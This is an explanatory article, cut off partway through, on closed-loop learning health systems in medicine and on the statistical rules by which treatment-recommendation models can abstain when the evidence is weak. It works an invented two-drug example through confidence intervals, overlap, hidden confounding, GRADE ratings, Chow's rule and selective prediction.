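# Closed-loop learning health systems that abstain when evidence is insufficient: design and safety

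## What a closed-loop learning health system is

A learning health system turns the records of routine care into knowledge and uses that knowledge in later care. In some designs, a computer model does part of this work by recommending treatments. The system is a closed loop if the recommendations affect treatment and engineers later update the model on the resulting records. Each patient's outcome can then improve the advice for later patients, but an error in one version of the model can also carry over into the next, because the model's advice affects the records used to update it. The records may also include too few patients of some kind to show which treatment suits them, so a safe system needs a way to abstain, that is, to give no recommendation for a case.

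### History and definition

The idea goes back to a workshop that the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, held in July 2006. The workshop summary, *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007), describes health care in which treating patients naturally produces new knowledge, which leads to continual improvement. Participants complained that randomised trials take too long, cost too much and leave doubts about whether the results hold for ordinary patients. The US was spending about a tenth of 1% of its health budget on finding out what works best.

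One of their examples involved no AI. Researchers at the health provider Kaiser Permanente used its prescription and patient records to study the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), and linked it to a higher risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. The study contributed to the manufacturer's decision to withdraw the drug.

The institute has since become the National Academy of Medicine, which now says on its *Learning Health System* page that science, informatics, incentives and culture should work together for "continuous improvement, innovation, and equity", with patients and families as active participants and new knowledge as a by-product of care. Neither wording requires a predictive model, and a model alone would not satisfy either. Gourishankar and Shalhout (2026) argue in *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* that predictive tools can be components of a learning health system,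 but that the system also needs people who monitor the tools, evaluate them and change care in response.

### The loop step by step

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A hospital chooses between two drugs, A and B, for the same condition. Its past patients fall into a common group and a rare group with kidney failure.

| Group | Drug | Patients | Complications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
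| Common | A | 4,500 | 540 | 12% |
| Common | B | 4,500 | 405 | 9% |
| Kidney failure | A | 190 | 38 | 20% |
| Kidney failure | B | 10 | 1 | 10% |

A closed loop at this hospital would run as follows:

1. Staff record each patient's characteristics, including kidney function, and the drug the patient received.
2. A model estimates the risk of complications on each drug for each kind of patient.
3. The system recommends a drug or abstains. For the common group it would recommend B.
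4. The clinician treats the patient, and may or may not follow the recommendation.
5. The hospital observes whether a complication follows within some fixed period.
6. Engineers retrain the model, which means fitting it again on records that now include these patients.

Real loops have more steps. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* (Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues, 2026) lists seven for networks of many hospitals that pool their electronic health records (EHRs). Before anyone can fit a model, the network has to protect patients' privacy, put the records into a common format and bring them together. Once the model is fitted, each hospital has to adapt it to its own patients and routines.

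### Predictions, treatment effects and error rates

An outcome prediction model estimates the chance of an outcome under the care patients usually receive. In the common group, 945 of 9,000 patients had a complication, so the prediction is 10.5%. In the kidney group, 39 of 200 had one, so the prediction is 19.5%. These predictions show that the kidney patients are high-risk, but they don't help in choosing between drugs A and B because each one combines patients on both drugs.

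Choosing a drug requires the treatment effect: the difference between the outcomes the same patients would have under one treatment and under another. For patients with characteristics *x*,

effect(*x*) = P(complication if given B | *x*) − P(complication if given A | *x*).

In the common group the estimate is 9% − 12% = −3 percentage points, or three fewer complications per 100 patients on B. In the kidney group it is −10 points, but the figure for B comes from ten patients, and one more complication among them would have erased the difference.

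Nobody can observe the same patient on both drugs, so the estimate compares different people. If doctors had reserved B for fitter patients, B would look better than A even if the drugs were identical. In a paper for the Institute of Medicine workshop, Robert Califf of Duke University concluded from years of work with clinical databases that no statistical analysis can fully replace randomisation in such comparisons. He still thought a good study of ordinary records was more informative than clinical experience alone.

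Such studies often rely on the propensity, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a given treatment. The propensity for B is 0.5 in the common group and 10/200 = 0.05 in the kidney group. A standard correction weights each patient by one divided by the propensity, so each kidney patient on B counts as twenty.

Developers usually judge prediction models by other measures, such as calibration and AUC. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, if a model predicts a 20% chance of breast cancer, about 20 of every 100 patients with that prediction should turn out to have it. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gave a random patient who had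 a complication a higher risk than a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model can have good calibration and a poor AUC, or the reverse. Suppose the hospital's model predicts a 19.5% risk of a complication for every patient with kidney failure and 10.5% for everyone else. Its calibration on the past records is perfect, but its AUC is only 0.51 because 945 of the 984 complications were among patients given the lower prediction.

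The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. If the hospital flags everyone with kidney failure, it flags 161 of the 8,216 patients who had no complication, a rate of 2%. Even at this low rate, 161 of the 200 flags are false alarms. None of these measures shows whether a patient would have done better on the other drug.

### Dosing loops, advisory loops and retraining loops

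Engineers and doctors use "closed loop" for different arrangements. In a dosing loop, a device adjusts a dose based on sensor readings, as some insulin pumps do using blood glucose readings. The rule that turns a reading into a dose can stay the same for years, even though the dose changes from minute to minute.

In an advisory loop, a model gives a clinician a risk estimate or recommendation, the clinician acts, and the patient's new test results become inputs for the next estimate. The model stays the same as the patient's record changes. *The HALO Model* (Zai, Adibuzzaman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for managing AI in learning health systems, describes prediction, risk grading and workflow support as the dominant forms of clinical AI. It adds that hospitals often build such models as one-off projects and evaluate them once.

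For a learning health system, the relevant sense of "closed loop" is a retraining loop, in which the outcomes of treatment change the model itself. In such a loop, the model's past advice can contaminate its training data.

Some systems retrain on feedback that doesn't show whether a treatment worked. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes NeoMedSys, a platform on which radiologists correct a model's labels on new scans. The platform uses these corrections to retrain the model in near real time. This makes the model better at labelling scans, but the corrections don't include what happened to the patients afterwards.

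### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive model has a defined process for changing its behaviour in response to new data. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and splits adaptation into two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm works out a change from new cases, and in the updating stage, the new version goes into use. If an update happens between March and June, the same kidney patient might get a recommendation of B in March and no recommendation in June.

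Scheduled and continuous retraining differ in the gap between those stages. With scheduled retraining, engineers collect a batch of records, fit a new version, test it and release it, and the model stays locked between releases. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes this kind of retraining for Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs. The developers retrained Fibresolve under a plan that the FDA had authorised in advance, and the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original on patients whose data were not used in the retraining. With continuous retraining, the model changes as data arrive, and nobody examines each version before it affects a patient. For safety purposes, a nightly automatic update counts as continuous retraining, even though it runs on a schedule.

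*From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer, judges that most medical AI systems in use are effectively locked, meaning that they do not learn from new data as they are used. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that 43 (5.4%) had an approved plan for later changes (reported by Eglovitch, 2026, in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Law is part of the reason. China's regulator, for instance, does not allow a device to keep learning while in use (*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*).

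### Training on clinicians' overrides

In step four of the loop, the clinician accepts or refuses the advice, which produces new data. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Designers usually count overrides as failures, but Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, propose training on them, much as developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers.

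Their system would store the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment arrangement and the later outcome. It would then sort overrides into five types, because they call for different corrections:

- Context: the clinician knows something the record lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine. The record needs more variables.
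- Judgment: the clinician has the same information and disagrees. This is direct evidence against the recommendation.
- Workflow: the clinician agrees but has no time today. The system discards the case.
- Protocol: a clinic rule takes precedence, and the system should take account of the rule.
- Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation, and needs support.

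Clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so a classifier has to infer the type, and it will sometimes be wrong.

The capability type is the new one. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 clinicians who receive a sound recommendation to start a heart failure drug. Thirty-five have little experience with it and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A model that gives every response equal weight would conclude that referral is better and stop recommending the drug, an error the paper calls suppression bias. The proposed remedy is to give skilled clinicians more weight:

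P(clinician prefers *a′* to *r*) = σ(β(κ) · [R(*s*, *a′*, *c*) − R(*s*, *r*, *c*)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

Here *r* is the recommendation and *a′* is the clinician's alternative. R is the learned value of an action for a patient in state *s* under payment arrangement *c*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The clinician's estimated skill, κ, ranges from 0 to 1.

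Whether this saves the recommendation depends on constants the paper doesn't specify. With 35 overrides and 15 acceptances, the bias remains unless each skilled acceptance counts more than 35/15 (about 2.3) times as much as each unskilled override.

The system's learning is also circular, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The system rates clinicians as skilled when the current model predicts their behaviour well, and then learns mostly from those clinicians. This would reinforce any mistake that the experienced clinicians share. As an outside check, developers would reject a model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. But patients whose clinicians override the advice differ from those whose clinicians follow it, so this check has the same problem of fair comparison as any estimate of a treatment effect.

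The most relevant failure for a system that abstains is what Singh and colleagues call the no-self-correction problem. Once the system stops showing a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so no new responses arrive to reveal a mistake. Override rates stay low and the system appears to work well, while some patients miss a referral they need. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing low-ranked recommendations and auditing the ones that have disappeared.

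The system would retrain its estimates of clinicians' skill weekly, its value model monthly, and both together each quarter. The proposal grew out of one live deployment in chronic care, where early attempts to learn from clinicians' feedback made some recommendations gradually disappear. The paper reports no test of whether the new method prevents this.

### How far routine care closes the loop

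Judging from published work, no system in routine care appears to have completed the retraining loop for choosing between treatments. The clear examples come from clinical trials, where the systems chose prompts and messages rather than drugs.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and Yan, 2024) describes Oralytics, a programme that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Its algorithm has run without human intervention in a trial since spring 2023. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes the cycle used in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a similar trial that aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. At regular intervals, such as every night or every week, the algorithm updates its estimates from each participant's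 circumstances, the prompts sent and the behaviour that followed, then uses the new estimates to decide on the next prompts. Oralytics uses a form of Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best one (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, 2024).

The REINFORCE trial used a similar loop to encourage patients to take medicines they had already been prescribed. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes how electronic pill bottles measured each day whether patients had taken their doses, and an algorithm used the results to choose among 128 text messages. In all these trials a bad choice does little harm, and in REINFORCE the result arrives the next day. But when a hospital chooses between A and B, a bad choice can injure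 someone, and a complication may not appear for weeks.

Routine care is much further behind. Kukhareva and colleagues examined 23 national networks of US health records, the largest with more than 200 million patients, and found 34 studies that had built AI models on them. Only four of the models were in use or had been tested prospectively in real care, and a model in use is not necessarily retrained on results. They conclude that the national infrastructure's ability to fully close the loop has not yet been shown. Their search excluded records held by a single health system, so it would have missed a hospital running a complete loop on its own data. Altitude's deployment is the closest published candidate for a complete loop, but the company has not reported how its retraining affected patients.

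## When evidence about a treatment is insufficient

A hospital's records can be weak evidence about a treatment for several reasons. There may be too few patients, or one of the drugs may never have been given to some kinds of patients. Doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons that nobody recorded. A new patient may be unlike anyone in the records, the records may be out of date, or studies may conflict. A system can test for each of these problems, but no test on the records alone can rule out unrecorded reasons for treatment. The system can only calculate how strong those reasons would have to be to change the answer.

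### Too few patients

The usual test for sample size is a confidence interval. If *p* is the complication rate on a drug and *n* the number of patients who took it, the 95% interval for the difference between drugs A and B is roughly

(*p*_A − *p*_B) ± 1.96 × √[*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B].

Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference. For the invented hospital, with positive numbers meaning fewer complications on B, the results are:

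| Group | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 3 points | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| Kidney failure | 10 points | −9 to 29 |

The evidence for the larger estimate is weaker. In the kidney group, B might do anything from preventing 29 complications per 100 patients to causing 9. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having only ten patients on B, so adding patients on A would hardly reduce it. If doctors kept prescribing B to 5% of kidney patients and the two complication rates stayed the same, the hospital would need about 760 kidney patients in total, compared with the 200 it has now, before the interval excluded zero.

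The formula is rough with so few patients. It implies that B's own complication rate could be as low as −9%, which is impossible. An exact calculation for one complication in ten patients puts the rate between 0.3% and 45%, which is hardly more useful.

A simpler test is to require a fixed minimum number of patients. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, suggest that a model could start by abstaining when it has the equivalent of fewer than ten patients behind a prediction. Drug B passes that test in the kidney group, with exactly ten patients, but a minimum meant for predictions can be much too low for comparing treatments.

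### Chance and ignorance

Even if the hospital knew B's complication rate exactly, it would not know which patients would have complications. Researchers call this remaining randomness aleatoric uncertainty and call lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. If B's true rate is 9%, collecting more records will make the hospital's estimate of that rate more precise, but 9 in 100 patients will still have a complication.

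Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, split the two apart for treatment effects:

Var(*Y*_B − *Y*_A | *x*) = E[Var(*Y*_B − *Y*_A | *x*, *ω*)] + Var(*μ*_B(*x*, *ω*) − *μ*_A(*x*, *ω*)).

*Y* is a patient's outcome on each drug, *ω* is one plausible version of the model, and *μ* is the average outcome that version predicts. The first term on the right measures chance, which is the spread of outcomes within each version. The second measures ignorance, which is how much the versions disagree about the treatment effect. Jesson and colleagues estimate the second term by running a neural network many times with random parts switched off and comparing the answers.

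Chance often accounts for most of the uncertainty in a prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia* (2026) describes a model that predicts dry mouth after radiotherapy, and chance made up most of its uncertainty in both groups of patients studied. Setting aside the patients with the most uncertain predictions still made the model more useful for the rest. But total uncertainty is a poor guide for choosing between drugs. If two drugs are well studied and a patient's risk is 50% on one and 30% on the other, the choice is easy even though the outcome is very uncertain.

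*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that what counts as chance also depends on the model. If some gene determined who reacts badly to B, the reactions would look random to a hospital that didn't test for it. Once the hospital began testing, it could learn the pattern.

Training on more patients removes only some of the uncertainty in a model's risk estimates. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk of cancer in the same 100 women with ovarian tumours, then repeated this with larger, synthetic training sets. When only the sample of training patients varied, the estimates for one woman typically spanned 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the source hospital varied too, the estimates still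 spanned 39 points with 10,000 patients. With that many patients, an average of 11% of models disagreed with the majority about whether a woman's risk reached the 10% threshold for surgery, barely down from 12% with 400. The AUC, the usual measure of quality, averaged 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so it did not reflect these differences.

### No overlap

A comparison of two drugs needs overlap, which means that every kind of patient has a real chance of receiving each drug. Formally, for some small margin *η*,

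*η* < P(patient receives B | *x*) < 1 − *η*.

The probability in the middle is the propensity, so the test is to estimate it and look for patients whose propensity is near 0 or 1. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* for patients in hospital with acute heart failure whose kidneys had begun to fail. Doctors had to decide whether to reduce diuretics, the drugs that drain excess fluid. The team compared treatments only for patients with propensities between 0.21 and 0.9. The invented kidney group, with a propensity of 0.05, would fall outside that range.

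A very high AUC is a bad sign in a propensity model. An AUC of 1 would mean that patients' characteristics perfectly separate those who got the drug from those who did not, leaving no comparable patients across the two groups. Gutman and colleagues note that clear guidelines can have this effect, because similar patients then nearly all get the same treatment.

Some gaps in the evidence are permanent. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) gives the example of NSAIDs, common painkillers that doctors avoid in patients with heart failure. If no such patient ever receives one, more records won't help. Statisticians call this a structural violation of overlap. In a random violation, patients of some kind could have received either drug but all happened to receive the same one, so more records may fill the gap.

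Software can find subgroups that lack overlap, but it can't explain why they lack it. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) applies an algorithm called PoRT, which found 14 such subgroups in a study of childhood exposure to violence. Under the paper's approach, subject experts decide whether each gap is structural. At the invented hospital, a kidney specialist would have to say whether doctors avoid B because it is dangerous for these patients or only out of habit.

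A cut-off on the propensity can also exclude the wrong patients. Jesson and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits standing in for patients. Half the images were nines, and one in nine of these received the "treatment", while every image of a two received it. The usual cut-offs would correctly exclude the twos, but they would also start to exclude the nines, even though there were twice as many treated nines as treated images of any other digit except two. Excluding cases this way could be worse than excluding them at random. If 200,000 kidney patients had a 5% propensity to receive B, 10,000 would be on it, which is plenty. A system therefore needs to check the number of patients on each drug as well as the share.

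### A patient unlike any in the data

If a 15-year-old arrives at a hospital whose records cover only adults, the propensity model may still produce an ordinary-looking propensity score, because it extrapolates from adults just as the outcome model does. Disagreement between versions of a model is a better warning, since the versions tend to disagree more about patients unlike those in their training data.

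Jesson and colleagues tested this on data from a programme for infants, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true treatment effects. They removed the children of unmarried mothers, about half the total, from the training data and tested the models on everyone. Each method could set aside half the cases. In one typical model, the error in the estimated effects was 1.3 when they set aside the cases with the most disagreement, and 2.3 when they used the propensity or chose cases at random. Disagreement worked best in all six models. It can still miss errors, because versions of one model share its design and can all make the same mistake.

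### Confident predictions without treatment effects

A model can predict outcomes very precisely without containing any information about a treatment effect. Suppose all of the hospital's 20,000 kidney patients took A, and 20% had a complication. The model could predict the risk for the next kidney patient to within about half a percentage point. But it would have no information about B, so doctors who took the 20% as a reason to switch to B would be guessing.

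*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes three "causal blind spots" that lead people to misread predictions in this way. Each comes from a common way of handling past treatment when building a model.

- **Using treatment as a predictor.** The PREDICT model estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine, it gives a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes only the entry for the medicine to "no", the risk falls to 8%. Stopping the medicine would almost certainly not help her. People who take it have often had high blood pressure in the past, which the model doesn't include and which raises their risk.
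- **Using only treated or only untreated patients.** A review found 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO. Yet 11 of them aimed mainly to help doctors decide whether to start it.
- **Ignoring treatment.** One model gave patients with both pneumonia and asthma a low risk of death. In the past, these patients had often received intensive hospital care, which is why they did well. A doctor who sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that produced it.

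Van Geloven and colleagues stress that larger datasets and more powerful models do not fix these errors. They recommend that a model meant to guide treatment should predict the outcome under each option the doctor is considering.

### Hidden confounding and sensitivity analysis

The medicine in the PREDICT example is a case of confounding, in which something affects both the treatment a patient receives and the outcome. A system can compare patients who are alike in that respect if the records include the confounder, but otherwise the confounding is hidden. In the invented hospital's common group, doctors may have favoured B for patients who looked fitter without writing that down, even though half the patients received each drug, as if assigned at random.

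No test on the records alone can rule out hidden confounding, as Gutman and colleagues explain. A randomised trial of the same drugs helps, because chance decides who gets which drug. *When Is Causal Inference Possible* (2025) proposes a test for hidden confounding that compares a trial with ordinary records, and *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) offers one that detects confounding above a chosen strength. A result that shows no confounding is weak reassurance, though, because such a test may find nothing when there is too little data, according to *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025). The paper describes a stricter test that assumes the confounding is too large unless the data show otherwise.

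Without a trial, the remaining option is sensitivity analysis, which asks how much hidden confounding it would take to change the conclusion. A standard version, set out in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021), uses a number Γ (gamma):

1/Γ ≤ [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*e*/(1 − *e*)] ≤ Γ.

Here *e* is the propensity based on recorded characteristics, and *s* is the propensity based on those characteristics and the hidden factor. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. For each larger value, the records are consistent with a range of treatment effects, which *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) calls an ignorance interval.

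Because the common group has a propensity of 0.5, the true complication rate on each drug can be anywhere from (1 + 1/Γ)/2 to (1 + Γ)/2 times the observed rate. With Γ = 1.2, the rate on A could be as low as 11.0% instead of 12%, and the rate on B as high as 9.9% instead of 9%. B's advantage would then be 1.1 points instead of 3, a difference that sampling error could explain.

| Γ | True chance of receiving B | B's advantage, ignoring sampling error | With 95% sampling error |
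|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| 1.1 | 48% to 52% | 2.0 to 4.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | 1.1 to 5.0 | −0.2 to 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | −1.3 to 7.5 | −2.6 to 8.9 |

So the narrow interval from 9,000 patients becomes inconclusive if a hidden factor shifts patients' chances of receiving B even slightly, from 50% to 45% or 55%. But this assumes the worst case, in which the hidden factor predicts as accurately as possible who will have a complication. Patients' actual fitness would predict complications much less well.

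People have to choose the value of Γ because it can't be determined from the records. One reasonable guide is how much a known factor, such as age, shifts the odds of treatment. Gutman and colleagues used a value of about 1.1 in their heart failure study. Even at that value, the better treatment was uncertain for 139 patients, about three in ten of those with overlap. Adding data from more patients would not reduce this kind of uncertainty, but recording the missing factor might.

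### Outdated records and conflicting studies

Old records can mislead because patients, measurements or the rest of their care have changed. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a model that UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the study, so its predictions depend on doctors still prescribing statins as they did then.

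A system can look for change by training a simple model to tell old records from recent ones. If the model does no better than chance, the recorded characteristics of patients probably haven't shifted much. The effect of the drugs could still have changed, for instance because the hospital now gives everyone a second medicine that prevents the same complication. Estimating the effect again from recent records alone would check this directly, but with fewer records the estimate is less precise. If only the latest tenth of the common group's records were usable, B's advantage would still be 3 points, but the interval would widen to between −1 and 7.

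The basic test for conflicting studies is whether the gap between two results is larger than chance would explain. Suppose a second hospital also treats 9,000 common patients and finds B 2 points worse, with complication rates of 14% on B and 12% on A. The gap between the hospitals is 5 points, more than five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A system that averaged the two results would get an advantage for B of 0.5 points, with an interval of −0.4 to 1.4. It could mistake this for good evidence that the drugs are about equally good, even though one hospital found a clear benefit from B and the other a clear harm.

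Results may conflict because the hospitals have different patients. *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026) develops tests of whether patient differences could explain a conflict between two trials. The tests use recorded proxies for the characteristic responsible, so nobody needs to have measured it directly. If they rule out patient differences, the conflict probably comes from how people ran the trials or gave the treatments.

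### GRADE, "insufficient evidence" and equipoise

GRADE, the most widely used system in medicine for describing weak evidence, rates the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. In *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues restate a 2017 definition in which the rating expresses how sure reviewers are that a treatment's real effect is above or below a chosen value, or within a given range.

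Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from ordinary records at low, according to *Core GRADE 4* (2025). Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, which *Proactive therapeutic drug monitoring of biologic drugs* lists, and most of them match a problem in the hospital's data:

- imprecision corresponds to too few patients
- risk of bias includes confounding
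- indirectness covers unfamiliar patients and outdated records
- inconsistency corresponds to conflicting studies
- publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, matters when a system also learns from published studies

GRADE has no separate category for missing overlap.

By these rules, the kidney group's evidence is very low certainty. It starts at low because it comes from ordinary records, and it drops further because its interval runs from serious harm to large benefit. *Corticosteroids for improving patient-relevant outcomes in HELLP syndrome*, a review about a dangerous complication of pregnancy, lowered the certainty by three levels for an interval like that. The common group's evidence is only low certainty, despite its narrow interval, because doctors chose who got which drug. The sensitivity analysis is another reason to be cautious about that evidence.

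GRADE panels can still give advice when the certainty of the evidence is low or very low, but the recommendation is conditional, according to a summary of the Core GRADE papers posted on the health forum HIFA. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which assesses screening and other preventive care, can abstain. It issues an "I statement" when the evidence is "lacking, of poor quality, or conflicting" and it can't weigh the benefits against the harms, according to its *Grade Definitions*. A list by the US National Institutes of Health, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, pairs these statements with the research that would settle them. For abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery, the research needed includes data on when surgeons should operate on women, whose aneurysms may rupture at a smaller size than men's.

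Automating ratings of clinical evidence may be hard. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 language models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations did better, with a median AUC of 0.72, but it relied mostly on wording. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better.

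Clinical equipoise is honest disagreement in the expert medical community about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman introduced the term in 1987, and equipoise is a common ethical condition for randomising patients. A system can lack evidence about a treatment even when there is no equipoise. The invented hospital has little evidence of its own about B in kidney failure, but trials elsewhere may have settled the question.

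Inherent uncertainty is easy to confuse with a lack of knowledge. In a survey of 136 US prescribers, *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options when a case was truly ambiguous, and no recommendation when the model lacked data. The paper classes ambiguous cases as aleatoric, including those where the literature doesn't clearly favour one treatment. But better trials could resolve many of those cases, so much of that uncertainty comes from what the whole profession doesn't yet know.

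### When two treatments are equally good

Suppose randomised trials give each drug to 10,000 patients and find a complication rate of 10.5% on both. The difference is zero, with an interval of about −0.85 to 0.85 points, so the trials have shown that the choice hardly matters for complications. A system that checks only whether the interval includes zero would wrongly class this result with the kidney group's, whose interval is −9 to 29 points.

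To separate the two cases, doctors and patients have to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter to them. If that difference is 1 point, the trial interval lies entirely between −1 and 1, and the system can report that the drugs are equivalent for this outcome. The patient can then choose by price, convenience or side effects. The kidney group's interval extends far beyond 1 point in both directions, so there is too little evidence to tell whether the drugs are equivalent for that group. GRADE's definition of certainty allows for a finding of equivalence, since reviewers can be highly certain that an effect lies in a range too small to matter.

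Equivalence is harder to show from ordinary records. If the same figures came from records in which half the patients took each drug, even a Γ of 1.1 would widen the range to about 1 point either way, before accounting for sampling error.

The USPSTF gives a service a D grade, which discourages its use, when it has moderate or high certainty that the service has no net benefit. It reserves the I statement for cases where it can't tell. When Tayebi Arasteh converted the USPSTF's grades to a four-level scale of evidence strength, both D and I became "very low". This affected few of the claims in the study, but a system trained on such labels would learn to confuse a treatment that doesn't work with one that nobody has properly tested.

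## Rules for abstaining from a recommendation

To decide whether to recommend a treatment when the evidence is weak, a system needs a rule that weighs the likely harm of recommending it against the harm of making no recommendation. The oldest such rules come from diagnosis and similar tasks, where someone can eventually check whether an answer was right. Rules for treatment are partly based on these, but they have to work without that check.

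### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. The system should abstain when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds *c*. For a patient whose probability of disease is *r*, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as follows:

- answer "disease" if *r* > 1 − *c*
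- answer "no disease" if *r* < *c*
- abstain if *r* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.2, the model answers "disease" whenever the probability of disease is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. If *c* is 0.5 or more, abstaining is never better than answering, because the more likely of the two answers is wrong at most half the time.

The invented hospital could use the rule to predict complications. With *c* = 0.15, it would predict "no complication" for common patients, whose risk is 10.5%, and abstain for kidney patients, whose risk is 19.5%.

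Often one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.5. If the probability of disease is *r*, the expected loss is 10*r* for answering "no disease", 1 − *r* for answering "disease" and 0.5 for abstaining. The system picks the option with the smallest expected loss, so it answers "no disease" when *r* is below 5%, answers "disease" when *r* is above 50% and abstains in between.

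Chow's rule minimizes expected loss, provided the probabilities are exact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The rule accounts for chance in the outcome but not for uncertainty in the estimated probability. For example, kidney patients on drug B have an estimated risk of 10%, so with *c* = 0.15 the system would predict "no complication", even though data from only ten patients are also consistent with a true rate of 45%.

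### Selective prediction

Developers often can't put a price on abstaining. In selective prediction they instead choose a target for coverage, the share of cases that the model answers, or for the error rate among those answers:

coverage = P(model answers), selective error = P(answer is wrong | model answers).

The model ranks cases by how likely it is to be wrong and abstains on those with the highest chance of error. For example, if that chance is 2% on 700 scans, 10% on 200 and 40% on 100, the model abstains first on those last 100.

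| Scans answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 74 | 7.4% |
| All but the hardest 100 | 90% | 34 | 3.8% |
| The easiest 700 | 70% | 14 | 2.0% |

The first 100 abstentions prevent 40 errors, and the next 200 prevent only 20. Chow showed that such diminishing returns hold generally under his rule, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. The two approaches lead to the same choices here. Chow's rule would stop at 90% coverage if an abstention counted as 0.2 of an error, and at 70% if it counted as 0.05.

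These rules depend on ranking cases correctly by their risk of error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives two algorithms that would learn the correct ranking with unlimited data. With limited data, a model can assign high confidence to its worst mistakes, so the system still makes recommendations in those cases. The targets are also averages across patients, so a hospital could report 98% coverage (the share of patients who receive a recommendation) while its system abstained for every patient with kidney failure.

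### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, apply it to medical exam questions in three steps:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers for calibration. For each one, compute a score of 1 − *f*, where *f* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
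2. Find the cut-off that a share 1 − *α* of these scores do not exceed.
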